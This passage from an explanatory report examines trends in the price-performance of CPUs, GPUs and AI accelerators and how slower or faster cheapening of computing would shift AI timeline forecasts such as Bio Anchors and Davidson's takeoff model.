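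Coyle and Hampton also combined CPUs and GPUs into one index. They tried several assumptions about the GPU share of computing, because nobody knows the real figure. If GPUs made up 5% of computing by the end of the period, the combined cost fell by 4% a year after 2015. If they made up half, it fell by 17% a year, slightly faster than the cost of GPU computing alone. This can happen because an average of two prices can fall faster than either when users move to the cheaper product. That part of the gain ends once the switch is complete, as with a move to spot instances.

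### Fewer bits per number

Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits. The 32-bit format, FP32, keeps about seven significant decimal digits, while the 16-bit format, FP16, keeps about three.

Suppose a program counts events by repeatedly adding 1 to a total. In FP16, the possible values just above 2,048 are two apart, so 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048 and the count stops there. In FP32, the count doesn't stop until it reaches 16,777,216.

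Rounding affects a neural network much less than it affects a counter, because the network's output depends on a very large number of values and small errors in them rarely matter. When a running total needs more precision, tensor cores can multiply in FP16 and add the results in FP32.

Numbers with fewer bits need smaller circuits and less memory. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, halving the number of bits usually doubles a tensor core's speed. The next table shows how this affects the price of computing on a single chip. The speeds come from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), and the price of $30,000 is Epoch AI's estimate for an H100 in 2023.

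| Format on an H100 | Peak speed, trillion operations per second | Price per trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| FP32, ordinary units | about 66 | $455 |
| TF32 (a shortened 32-bit format), tensor cores | 495 | $61 |
| FP16, tensor cores | 990 | $30 |
| INT8 (8-bit whole numbers), tensor cores | 1,980 | $15 |

Moving from FP32 to FP16 gives a developer 15 times as much arithmetic from the same chip. The shorter numbers account for only a factor of about two, and most of the rest comes from the tensor cores. Across the AI chips Epoch AI examined, the average gain was about eightfold. That is three doublings, which would take about seven years at the rate Epoch AI measured for FP32 speed.

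This also explains why older estimates vary so much. Epoch AI cites a 2019 analysis by Bergal in which GPU price-performance doubled every 4.4 years in FP32 but every 1.8 years for the fastest kind of FP16 operation. The second figure is shaky because it is based on only nine data points, by Epoch AI's count.

Performance per dollar has improved much more slowly for weather models and engineering simulations, which often need 64-bit numbers. AI Impacts found no progress in 64-bit speed per dollar over five years. Del Sozzo and colleagues later found that it grew by only 5% a year on Nvidia data centre GPUs with few 64-bit units, taking 14 years to double. The 64-bit speed of Nvidia's flagship chips has also fallen since peaking with the H100 in 2022, and by 2025 AMD's best GPU was 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at 64-bit work. Users who need high precision can switch makers, but they don't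 benefit from the headline fall in AI computing costs.

The number of bits used to represent each number can't keep falling either, because two more halvings from 4 bits would leave only one. Nvidia has advertised a 1,000-fold gain in AI computing speed between 2016 and 2024, from 19 trillion operations per second in 16-bit format to 20,000 trillion in 4-bit format. Going from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of about four. Another factor of two comes from a feature that skips zeros, which works only if at least half the numbers are zero in a regular pattern. Other improvements, including tensor cores, account for the remaining factor of about 130.

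### The newest estimates

Del Sozzo and colleagues studied 102 Nvidia data centre GPUs released up to 2025, using tensor core speeds for chips that had tensor cores. FP16 speed per dollar grew by 41% a year, doubling every 2.0 years, and FP32 speed per dollar grew by 31% a year, doubling every 2.5 years. Launch prices rose by about 15% a year, but FP16 speed rose by 62% a year.

Epoch AI earlier reported that leading AI chips became 30% more cost-effective each year, which doubles performance per dollar every 2.6 years. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) fitted a trend to Epoch AI's data and found that the cost of FP16 computing fell by 30% a year, a faster rate that doubles performance per dollar every 1.9 years. When the paper rated each chip at the lowest precision its tensor cores support, cost fell by 41% a year, which doubles performance per dollar every 1.3 years, but this includes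 the gains from using shorter numbers.

Epoch AI's latest estimate avoids that problem by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits in its format. A chip that does 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second gets the same score as one that does 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations. Epoch AI then divides the combined score of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers spent on them, so popular chips count for more:

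performance per dollar = total performance of chips sold / total spending on them

Between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, this measure grew by 49% a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's trends page still listed this figure in its 5 November 2026 update (Epoch AI (2026)).

The data cover only three years, and growth was very uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The 90% confidence interval for annual growth over the whole period is 36% to 66%. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year, or a doubling time of 2.1 years.

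A longer comparison supports a rate in this range. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016. That is also an improvement of 49% a year over nine years. Part of the gain came from adding tensor cores, which the P100 lacked.

Most of the improvement came from new chips rather than price cuts, much as on AWS. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, a 13% drop.

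### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Doubling time of price-performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, Wikipedia data | to 2017 | Best-value GPUs, FP32 | 3.0–4.8 years |
| AI Impacts, PassMark data | to 2017 | Best-value GPUs, PassMark's benchmark | 3.7 years |
| Epoch AI | 2006–2021 | All 470 GPUs, FP32 | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI | 2006–2021 | Best-value GPU each month, FP32 | 2.95 years |
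| Epoch AI | 2006–2021 | GPUs used for machine learning, FP32 | 2.1 years |
| Coyle and Hampton | 2006–2015 | Epoch AI's 470 GPUs, FP32 | 2.1 years |
| Coyle and Hampton | from 2015 | Epoch AI's 470 GPUs, FP32 | 3.7 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2007–2025 | Nvidia data centre GPUs, FP32 | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2007–2025 | Nvidia data centre GPUs, FP16 | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | AI chips sold, adjusted for number of bits | 1.7 years |

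A study's result depends heavily on which chips it counts. A list of all GPUs includes many gaming cards that no AI company would buy, while Del Sozzo and colleagues leave out Google's and Amazon's chips. Weighting chips by sales comes closest to measuring what AI companies get for their money, but the result then depends on how quickly companies replace one generation with the next.

Nearly all the estimates use theoretical peak speed, which real programs don't reach. Epoch AI cites 20% to 70% of peak for AI training and 5% to 20% for common supercomputing work. AI Impacts argued that this shouldn't affect the trend as long as the ratio of actual to peak speed stays roughly constant. That assumption now looks weaker, because memory has improved more slowly than computing speed. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, memory read speed per dollar grew by only about 8% a year, compared with 41%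 for FP16 speed per dollar. For example, if peak speed per dollar rose fourfold but the share in use fell from 50% to 30%, useful work per dollar would rise only 2.4-fold.

Prices are even less certain than speeds. Nvidia usually publishes no official price for its top data centre chips, and large buyers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of their GPUs out of the price analysis for lack of data. Epoch AI uses estimates of what buyers paid, but for Google's and Amazon's chips it uses what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. On this basis, Amazon's Trainium2 appears to offer almost twice the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300, partly because the GB300's price includes Nvidia's profit and Trainium2's doesn't include Amazon's.

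A chip also needs a server to run. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI divided the price of a complete Nvidia server by eight, the number of GPUs it contains. If the other server parts improve more slowly than GPUs, a series based on server prices will show slower progress than one based on chip prices alone.

Without the adjustment for inflation, Epoch AI's 49% a year becomes 45%.

### Renting accelerators on AWS

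A customer who rents AI chips pays for all of this hardware and the provider's profit. Steinert and colleagues compared AWS's accelerator instances by 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar of rent. This measure rose 4.7-fold from the p3 family, launched in 2017, to the g6e family, launched in 2024. It doubled about every three years, twice as fast as for AWS's CPU instances, even with Graviton included.

The g6e's GPU, the L40S, can do 91.6 trillion operations per second, almost six times the 15.7 trillion of the p3's V100. Work per dollar rose only 4.7 times, so the rent per GPU must have gone up by about a quarter. The L40S also belongs to a line with far fewer 64-bit units than the V100, so a customer who needs 64-bit precision could be worse off after switching to the g6e.

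The gain was much larger for customers who moved to Amazon's own chip, Trainium2. The trn2 family, which uses that chip and also dates from 2024, offers 15.7 times as much 32-bit speed per dollar as the p3, equivalent to doubling every 1.8 years. Each Trainium2 is 11.5 times as fast as the p3's GPU and rents for about 27% less.

Steinert and colleagues take this as a sign that specialised hardware is currently worthwhile. But the comparison uses peak speeds, and the ratio could be quite different for the shorter number formats in which AI developers do much of their work. As with Graviton, the software also has to support the chip. Most AI software runs best on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which Del Sozzo and colleagues consider a large part of the company's success. A customer who has to rewrite programs for Trainium gets less than the 15.7-fold gain.

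Rental prices can also rise for a while, against the hardware trend. The 38% rise in AWS's price for reserved GPUs during 2026 cancels about ten months of progress at Epoch AI's rate of 49% a year. Epoch AI's sales data end in 2025, before that increase.

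## What does slower cheapening do to AI forecasts?

If computing prices fell more slowly, most current AI forecasts would move back by about a year as long as developers keep spending more on training, but the delay could be decades once that spending levels off. Cheaper chips account for only about a quarter of the recent growth in the amount of computing used in the largest training runs. The best-known forecasts also assume that performance per dollar improves at rates close to those measured for AI chips. The much slower improvement in CPUs matters mainly for the cost of running AI systems that use ordinary software.

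### The assumptions in the main forecasts

Many forecasts ask when developers will be able to afford enough computing to train an AI system with a given level of ability. Forecasters count this computing in FLOP, the total number of floating-point operations in a training run. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, splits it into three factors:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

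Software here means the quality of the training methods, so it doubles if better methods halve the FLOP needed to train the same system. FLOP per dollar accounts for the price of computing. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* also has hardware price-performance as a separate input, which users can change.

The most optimistic assumption, that computing power per dollar doubles faster and faster, goes back to the inventor Ray Kurzweil. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) plots computing power per $1,000 since 1900, and the curve bends upwards even on a logarithmic scale. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, fits a curve to this plot and gets a doubling time of 0.93 years for 2023. If that curve continued, computing would become about 1,000 times cheaper by 2030, compared with about ten times at a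 constant rate.

Prices haven't followed the steeper line so far. Performance per dollar grows about 3.3-fold in three years at the rate Epoch AI measured for AI chips from 2023 to 2025, but it would grow more than ninefold with a doubling time of 0.93 years. A former chip designer also objected in the comments that doubling times have been getting longer. Using Wikipedia's price records, he found that successive 100-fold improvements took six years (to 2003), nine years (to 2012) and 11 years (to 2023).

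Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made a more moderate assumption. People usually call it Bio Anchors because it uses biological comparisons, such as the computing power of the human brain, to estimate how much computing AI needs. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, a study from a Stanford research programme, Cotra assumed that FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years and levels off after a millionfold gain by 2100.

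Cotra also sketched how computing could become about 144 times cheaper in 20 years. Better transistors would contribute a factor of three and chip designs for AI a factor of six. Lower sale prices, economies of scale and spreading research costs over longer product lives would each contribute a factor of two. That is a doubling every 2.8 years, slightly slower than the assumed rate, which would give a 256-fold gain in the same time. Cotra thought the price forecast was probably the least informed part of the model.

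In 2022, Cotra kept the 2.5-year doubling time but raised the starting amount of computing per dollar almost tenfold. At that doubling time, a tenfold increase takes about eight years, so an error in today's price can affect a forecast as much as an error in the trend. Cotra's median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2040, mainly for other reasons, such as a less demanding definition of transformative AI.

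In Davidson's model, the rate of hardware progress depends on how much the world spends on chip research and how much of that research AI can do. Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update*, found that hardware improved only very slowly under the original settings. Epoch AI reports improvement of 35% to 60% a year, which means a doubling every 1.5 to 2.3 years. To match this, Crox raised the annual growth rate of hardware research's share of the world's capital, labour and computing from 1% to 14%.

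At the other extreme, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington, held the price of computing constant in its projection of training costs. It assumed that the largest training runs would keep doubling in size every 3.4 months, or about 11.5-fold a year. The price trend hardly matters at that pace, because the cost of a training run rises 1,000-fold in 2.8 years at constant prices and in 3.4 years if price-performance improves by 49% a year.

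The same is true of forecasts with near dates. The forecasting group AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, its members Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland give median dates of 2029 and the early 2030s for AI that can do all coding. Over three years, computing becomes 3.3 times cheaper at the pace of AI chips and 1.4 times cheaper at the pace of AWS's CPU instances. Developers could make up this 2.4-fold difference with less than a year of algorithmic progress at current rates.

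### How long a thousandfold gain takes

The effect of the price trend is largest when nothing else improves. If a forecast requires 1,000 times as much computing for the same money, the wait is

years = doubling time × log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 × doubling time

| Doubling time | Wait for 1,000 times | What researchers measured | Forecasts it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 years | 17 years | AI chips sold, 2023–2025 | AI training in the next few years |
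| 2.0 years | 20 years | Nvidia data centre GPUs, FP16 | AI training over a longer period |
| 2.5 years | 25 years | All GPUs up to 2021, FP32 | Cotra's |
| 3.7 years | 37 years | All GPUs after 2015, FP32 | Cautious forecasts of AI training |
| 6.3 years | 63 years | AWS CPU instances, including Graviton | Ordinary software |
| 10 years | 100 years | AWS CPU instances, Intel and AMD only | Software that can't move to ARM |

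Cotra's assumption is in the middle of the measured GPU rates, and Crox's range includes the most recent rate. Under the old trend that Grace described, computing became ten times cheaper every four years, which would make it a thousand times cheaper after 12 years. No currently measured rate for AI chips is that fast.

Using a CPU rate instead of Cotra's would lengthen the wait from 25 years to 63. A CPU rate is usually the wrong one to use, because developers train large models on accelerators, which have improved much faster than CPUs. Cloud prices for accelerators are more useful, but the largest developers own their chips or negotiate private rates.

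*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of estimating training costs for models that were among the ten with the most training compute when they came out. It estimated the cost of the final training run from hardware and electricity prices for 41 models, and also by multiplying hours of chip use by posted cloud prices for 36. The cloud method gave costs about twice as high on average, but the growth rates were almost the same, at 2.5 times a year with cloud prices and 2.4 times with hardware prices. Posted accelerator prices can therefore be a good guide to the trend in training costs even when they overstate what developers pay.

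### What made training runs grow

The computing in a training run is the product of three factors:

training compute = money spent on hardware × FLOP/s per dollar × length of the run

The formula needs the growth in the purchase price of the hardware, which Cottier and colleagues put at 2.5 times a year. Their figure of 2.4 times a year is the growth in amortised cost, which is the part of the hardware's value that a run uses up, plus electricity. A longer run uses up more value, so the 2.4 figure already includes run length, and using it in the formula would count run length twice.

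They also report that runs became 1.2 times as long each year. Dividing 2.4 by 1.2 suggests that purchase costs grew by a factor of only 2.0 a year, and they attribute the gap to different models in the two datasets. They use price-performance growth of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or 38%, based on 32-bit speed.

Because the factors multiply, each one's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total. The table's middle column replaces the 38% with Epoch AI's more recent 49%. The last column also lowers the assumed growth in spending to a doubling each year. Wachter and Wachter report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026) that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and that forecasts for 2026 are roughly twice as high.

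| Yearly growth (share of total) | Rates from Cottier and colleagues | Newer price-performance | Newer price-performance, slower spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on hardware | 2.5 times (64%) | 2.5 times (61%) | 2.0 times (54%) |
| Price-performance | 1.38 times (23%) | 1.49 times (27%) | 1.49 times (31%) |
| Length of runs | 1.2 times (13%) | 1.2 times (12%) | 1.2 times (14%) |
| Training compute | 4.1 times | 4.5 times | 3.6 times |

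Spending was the largest factor in every case. The last column is the roughest estimate, because the five companies' capital investment also pays for cloud customers' servers, buildings and other things. But its total matches the figure of 3.6 times a year in the Astral Codex Ten blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), which relies on Epoch AI's data. The other two totals fit the four to five times a year that Crox takes from Epoch AI.

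This is why training compute could grow quickly while chips got cheaper slowly. If price-performance had improved by only 11.6% a year, as it did on AWS's CPU instances, training compute would still have grown 3.3-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold.

Hardware is also only part of the cost of developing a model. For four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in detail, including OpenAI's GPT-4, staff pay, including company shares, made up 29% to 49% of the total, computing hardware 47% to 64%, and energy 2% to 6%. The hardware share includes servers and networking as well as chips, so halving chip prices would have cut the total by less than a third.

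### When spending stops growing

Spending can't keep growing 2.5 times a year for long. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy. Extending their trend from GPT-4's release in March 2023 puts the cost at about $26 billion by the start of 2027 and $400 billion by the start of 2030, which is more than the five technology firms' total investment in 2025. Wachter and Wachter warn that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their investment.

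The amortised cost of a single run is much lower, because the developer keeps the chips. GPT-4's final run cost about $40 million by this measure, and the trend reaches $1 billion at the start of 2027. The trend may underestimate costs, since Anthropic's chief executive said in 2024 that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year.

Longer runs can't replace growing budgets either. If runs started at 100 days and became 20% longer each year, after seven years they would take about a year, and the chips would be outdated by the time a run finished.

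The next table shows how long training compute takes to grow 1,000-fold before and after this change.

| Doubling time of price-performance | Spending grows 2.5 times and runs 1.2 times a year | Both stay constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 years | 4.6 years | 17 years |
| 2.5 years | 5.0 years | 25 years |
| 3.7 years | 5.4 years | 37 years |
| 6.3 years | 5.7 years | 63 years |
| Price never falls | 6.3 years | never |

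As long as budgets keep growing, the wait would lengthen by less than two years even if computing stopped getting cheaper. If budgets stay constant, the wait is 46 years longer at the slowest rate of price decline than at the fastest.

Crox expects the current pace to last until about 2030, when the data centres for the next generation of models would cost each leading company hundreds of billions of dollars. The central scenario therefore has training compute growing fourfold a year at first and 2.5-fold a year by 2029. Hardware improves by a constant 35% a year, so the share of growth from cheaper hardware rises from 22% to 33%. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) also predicts that compute growth will probably start to slow around 2029.

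Davidson describes a similar change in a simple version of the model that leaves out AI automation. At first, effective compute grows about fivefold a year, partly because the largest training run uses a growing share of the world's AI chips. When that share can't rise further, growth falls to about 2.5-fold a year.

The later the date a forecast gives, the more it depends on chip prices. An error in the price trend hardly affects the date if AI reaches the forecast level of capability by 2029. But if AI hasn't reached that level when budgets level off, most further growth in training compute has to come from better and cheaper chips.

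Developers benefit in one way when computing gets cheaper more slowly, because the chips they own keep their value for longer. Cottier and colleagues assume that a chip loses value as fast as newer chips improve. At 38% a year, a $30,000 chip loses about $8,300 in its first year. At 11.6% a year, the rate for AWS's CPU instances, it would lose about $3,100. A developer with a fixed yearly budget could then keep using its old chips and add new ones, as long as electricity and repairs didn't cost too much. This would soften a slowdown for some years but not prevent it.

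### Better algorithms

The strongest reason to expect progress despite slower hardware gains is that developers need ever less computing to train a model of the same quality. Crox uses Epoch AI's estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, which halves the computing needed about every eight months. At that rate, algorithms contribute as much as rising budgets and longer training runs combined (2.5 × 1.2 = 3).

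Cotra's 2020 forecast greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. It relied mainly on a study of image recognition in which the computing needed halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this to two to three years, partly because researchers can directly optimise a narrow task like image recognition but not the much broader task of training transformative AI. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* identifies this underestimate as the main reason the forecast now looks about 20 years too late. The post describes Cotra and Davidson as fairly accurate on spending and FLOP per dollar. For hardware prices, that description fits Cotra better than Davidson, whose original settings Crox had to change.

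Updating the growth rates of computing and algorithms in Davidson's model moved its forecast for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox then added an estimate that 2024 AI systems could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which moved the date to late 2028.

The price of hardware matters much less to this result. According to Crox, full automation would require about 200,000 times the effective compute of the 2024 systems. If effective compute grew 12-fold a year, developers would reach that level in 4.9 years. If computing stopped getting cheaper, growth would be about eightfold a year and developers would need 5.9 years. This simple calculation leaves out AI's own contribution to research, which the full model includes.

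The threefold figure is uncertain. Crox notes that Epoch AI had few data points, combined different tests and couldn't separate better algorithms from better training data. The pace also varies by task. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says later research found differences of about tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

Algorithmic progress also depends partly on the price of computing, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. In Davidson's model, each doubling of research inputs, such as staff and computing, produces 1.25 doublings of software performance. To get a threefold yearly gain in software performance, Crox assumes inputs grow 2.4-fold a year (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3).

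Suppose research budgets stop growing along with training budgets, and research inputs grow only because computing gets cheaper. If price-performance improves by a factor of g each year, then

yearly growth in effective compute = g × g^1.25 = g^2.25

At 49% a year, algorithms improve 1.65 times a year instead of three times, and a 1,000-fold gain in effective compute takes almost eight years. The same gain takes 16 years at a doubling time of 3.7 years and 28 years at the CPU doubling time of 6.3 years. Better algorithms therefore shorten the wait by more than half, but chip prices still matter. The calculation overstates progress because more computers can't fully replace more researchers, though it would understate progress if AI systems took over much of the research.

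### Specialised chips

*Transformative AI and Compute* borrows a distinction between a fast and a slow lane from the researchers Thompson and Spanuth. Products with high demand and predictable calculations get specialised chips and move to the fast lane. Everything else stays on general-purpose processors. Bitcoin mining is an extreme example of the fast lane, since miners can't make money without chips built for that one calculation.

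AI clearly runs on chips that are improving faster than general-purpose ones, which is a good reason to use accelerator rates in forecasts. But adding a bonus for specialisation would count the same gain twice, because the 1.7-year doubling time already covers specialised chips from Google and Amazon, and Cotra's breakdown includes a factor of six for AI chip designs.

The next round of specialisation could be larger. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* describes chips from several companies that differ greatly from GPUs, including Taalas designs with a particular AI model built into the circuits. Such a chip could be very cheap to run but of little use for training new models, so it might change the cost of using AI without affecting forecasts of training. The article also argues that future hardware is increasingly unlikely to follow historical trend lines, and that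 FLOP/s is becoming a poor way to compare designs. Both points make any single rate of progress less reliable, whether actual progress turns out faster or slower.

### The trend has recovered before

Supporters of Kurzweil's view point out that progress in each computing technology eventually slowed and another technology replaced it. According to the LessWrong post, recent measurements cover only the GPU's part of a much longer curve. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, a paper from the Santa Fe Institute, also examines long-run accelerating growth but raises doubts about whether past trends can last.

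History offers some support for a recovery, since Nordhaus's data show slow progress in the 1960s and 1970s followed by much faster growth. But the slow period lasted two decades. At its rate of at most 30% a year, computing becomes at most about 14 times cheaper in ten years, compared with about 360 times at the later rate of 80%. A forecast for the 1970s that assumed the faster rate would have overestimated the improvement by a factor of at least 26, even though that rate did arrive later.

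A century-long average is therefore a weak guide to the next ten years. Commenters on the LessWrong post add that transistors can't become smaller than atoms and that erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. The post's author replies that prices could fall through cheaper manufacturing even if chips stopped improving. Lower profit margins would also reduce prices, but only once. If competition halved the price of AI chips, buyers would gain the equivalent of 1.7 years of progress at the recent rate.

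Forecasters can allow for a recovery by using a range of rates. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised Bio Anchors for using single values for the price trend and algorithmic progress, which made the forecast look more certain than it was.

### AI that designs chips

AI may speed up hardware research. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a slide deck on Davidson's framework, describes a loop in which better AI automates more research, which improves hardware faster and makes computing cheaper, so developers can train even better AI.

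Davidson's model includes this loop. In its best-guess case, it takes about 12 years to go from AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them if people do all the research, and about five years if AI helps. That help speeds up progress in chips and algorithms and affects the wider economy, so better chip design explains only part of the difference.

Most of AI's contribution also comes late. In Crox's updated version, hardware efficiency improves about 10,000-fold in the two years around full automation, and algorithms improve by one to ten million times. About three-quarters of the overall growth comes in the year after full automation. AI-designed chips could therefore greatly affect what happens after full automation but do little to make it happen sooner.

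The 10,000-fold gain is also hard to believe. It would mean a doubling time of under two months, although the same model assumes a year between a chip's design and its production. Unlike new software, which can run on existing machines immediately, a new chip has to be made in a factory. A forecast shouldn't assume that AI will make up for slower price declines before it can do most research by itself.

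### Where CPU prices matter directly

An AI agent that writes software needs AI chips, such as GPUs, to run the model and ordinary processors (CPUs) to run the code it writes. Training a model by trial and error on programming tasks also takes CPUs, to run the code from each attempt. As data centres install more CPUs per GPU to run agents, CPU prices have a larger effect on the cost of using AI.

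Davidson counts a task as readily automatable by AI only if there is enough computing power for AI to replace everyone who does it. The longer *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that matching the computing power of a human brain takes ten of Nvidia's A100 GPUs, which would cost about $10 an hour to rent. Suppose each such AI worker also needs an m9g.2xlarge, the Graviton instance with eight vCPUs, at $0.391 an hour. The CPU would then make up about 4% of the bill.

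That share grows because the two prices fall at different rates. The table assumes that the AI chips improve by 49% a year and that the CPU instance improves threefold in ten years. The second row is for an agent that uses a smaller model or runs more software.

| CPU share of the cost now | After 5 years | After 10 years | Fall in total cost over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 14% | 41% | 33 times |
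| 20% | 51% | 82% | 12 times |

The AI chips alone would become 54 times cheaper. A forecast that assumed the whole agent would get cheaper at the same rate would underestimate its cost in ten years by a factor of 1.6 in the first row and 4.4 in the second. The error would be larger on Intel and AMD instances.

Agents may come to need less CPU time per task, for example by making fewer failed attempts. Many of their test runs are also short enough to use spot instances, which would bring a one-time saving. Davidson adds that heavy demand for AI chips could push their prices back up, which would keep the AI part of the bill expensive and make the CPU share grow more slowly.
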